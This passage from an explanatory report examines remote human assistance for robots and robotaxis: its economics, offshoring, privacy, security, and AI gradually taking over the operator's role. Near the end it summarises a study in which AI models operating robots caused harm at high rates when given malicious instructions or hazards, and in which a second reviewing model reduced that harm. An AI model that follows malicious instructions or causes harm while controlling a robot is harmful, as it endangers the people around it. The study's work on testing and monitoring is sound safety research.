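Motional's figure implies that total requests fell by 89 percent if the other kinds of request stayed as common as before. If the others became more common, for instance because the cars started driving in harder places, the total fell by less.

### A bridge that could become a resting place

Remote staff let a company sell a robot's work before the robot is fully reliable. Customers pay for the result, and the staff handle the rare failures. The staff's corrections can also become training data. A robot that fails once in 100 attempts would be useless in an unattended shop, but it can earn money if a worker in Manila takes control and picks up the can it dropped. This matters for the forecasts because robots could start doing useful work well before AI has solved the last control problems.

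Help from remote workers can hide how far a robot is from working on its own. A shopkeeper who sees full shelves every morning can't tell whether the robot needed help twice in the night or 40 times. The robot company knows, but it has good reasons to keep the number from competitors and investors.

Progress may also slow as the rate falls, because companies tend to fix the common problems first. Suppose a robot has 1,000 different reasons to call for help, and the second most common occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Engineers would halve the number of calls by fixing the 24 most common causes. They would have to fix another 130 to halve it again, and about 240 more for the next halving. A better policy can deal with many causes at once, as Serve's seems to have done, so the slowdown isn't inevitable. Woowa Brothers halved its rate three times in under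 two years without showing a slowdown yet. But the head of the company's robotics laboratory, quoted in *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화⋯라이더와 공존시대 연다* (전, 2026), describes a continuing fight to reduce the last 1 percent.

The financial incentive to reduce interventions also shrinks as robots need less help. If operators are paid $20 an hour, a robot that needs 0.3 of an operator costs $6 an hour in remote help, and cutting its interventions by 90 percent saves $5.40 an hour. The same improvement in a robot that needs 0.005 of an operator saves only 9 cents an hour. Vogt said in 2023 that Cruise's cars received remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time, and that this was already so low that there was little to gain from reducing it much further. A company in that position may keep its remote staff indefinitely and have its engineers work on cheaper sensors or expansion to new cities.

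### Offshoring, privacy and security

Markey's office objects to remote assistants abroad because they may not know American road rules, their connections are slower, and they fall under foreign data laws. Of the seven companies, only Waymo uses them. About half of its remote assistants are in the Philippines, and they are required to have a Philippine driving licence but not an American one.

A ban on foreign assistants would hardly affect Waymo's finances. Keeping 35 assistant posts filled day and night takes about 147 full-time workers. If each cost $40,000 a year more in the United States, the total would be about $6 million, or 28 cents for each of Waymo's roughly 21 million annual trips. A ban would hurt a company that sells continuously piloted housework much more, because the pilot's wage makes up a large part of its price.

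Privacy is also a bigger obstacle in homes than on roads. Motional's assistants see only footage from the outside cameras, which is enough to judge a blocked lane. NEO's pilots have to see the kitchen they are cleaning, and perhaps the family in it. 1X has said that owners will approve each session, mark rooms as off limits and have the software blur people. These measures help, but blurring people doesn't hide a letter on the table or the layout of the house.

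The security risk depends on what the remote link can do. Someone who broke into Aurora's system could send bad advice, but the truck is designed to reject unsafe advice and can't be steered remotely. A home robot under continuous remote control lacks that protection because it has to follow the commands of whoever is piloting it. Its maker can limit its speed and force, but if it is strong enough to carry laundry, an intruder could still use it to open a back door.

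### AI in the pilot's seat

AI could take over remote work in stages. As a copilot, it might watch every robot's camera, summarise what went wrong before a person joins, and suggest a fix for the person to approve. Motional's cars already send a proposed plan along with a request for help. In teleoperation, the operator might point at a cup while software guides the robot's fingers and limits their force, which would reduce the harm from delay and from the operator's lack of touch. In the last stage, the AI would answer requests itself and people would check a sample of its decisions.

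AI seems likely to take over advising robots before it takes over piloting them. General-purpose models still take seconds to make each decision, which is too slow for continuous control but about as fast as Waymo's human assistants. The easier requests, such as checking whether a passenger has left the car clean, require little more than looking at a picture. Companies could also run extra copies of an AI adviser during a surge like the one in San Francisco, if enough computing power was available.

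The staffing savings could be smaller than they first appear, because the AI would resolve the easy requests and leave people with the hard ones. Suppose each robot asks for help once every ten hours and an AI copilot handles 90 percent of the requests. If the remaining requests still took three minutes each, staffing would fall from 0.005 to 0.0005 of an operator per robot. If they took 15 minutes each, it would fall only to 0.0025.

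The AI must also avoid making a dangerous situation worse. *LEASH* (Huang, 2026) tested six leading models operating robots on 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks, with dangers such as malicious instructions and hazards that appear partway through a task. The models generally caused harm at high rates. Adding a second model to review the task, each action and each irreversible step reduced the harm considerably, and the robots still completed most of their tasks.

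An AI pilot may also make the same mistakes as the robot's own software, whereas a person is useful partly because they make different ones. If the robot and the AI pilot learned from similar pictures, both might mistake the same reflection for an open doorway, and every copy of the pilot would make that mistake across the fleet. Companies can measure this overlap before they remove the human staff by giving the AI thousands of recorded requests and checking whether it fails on the same ones as the robot.
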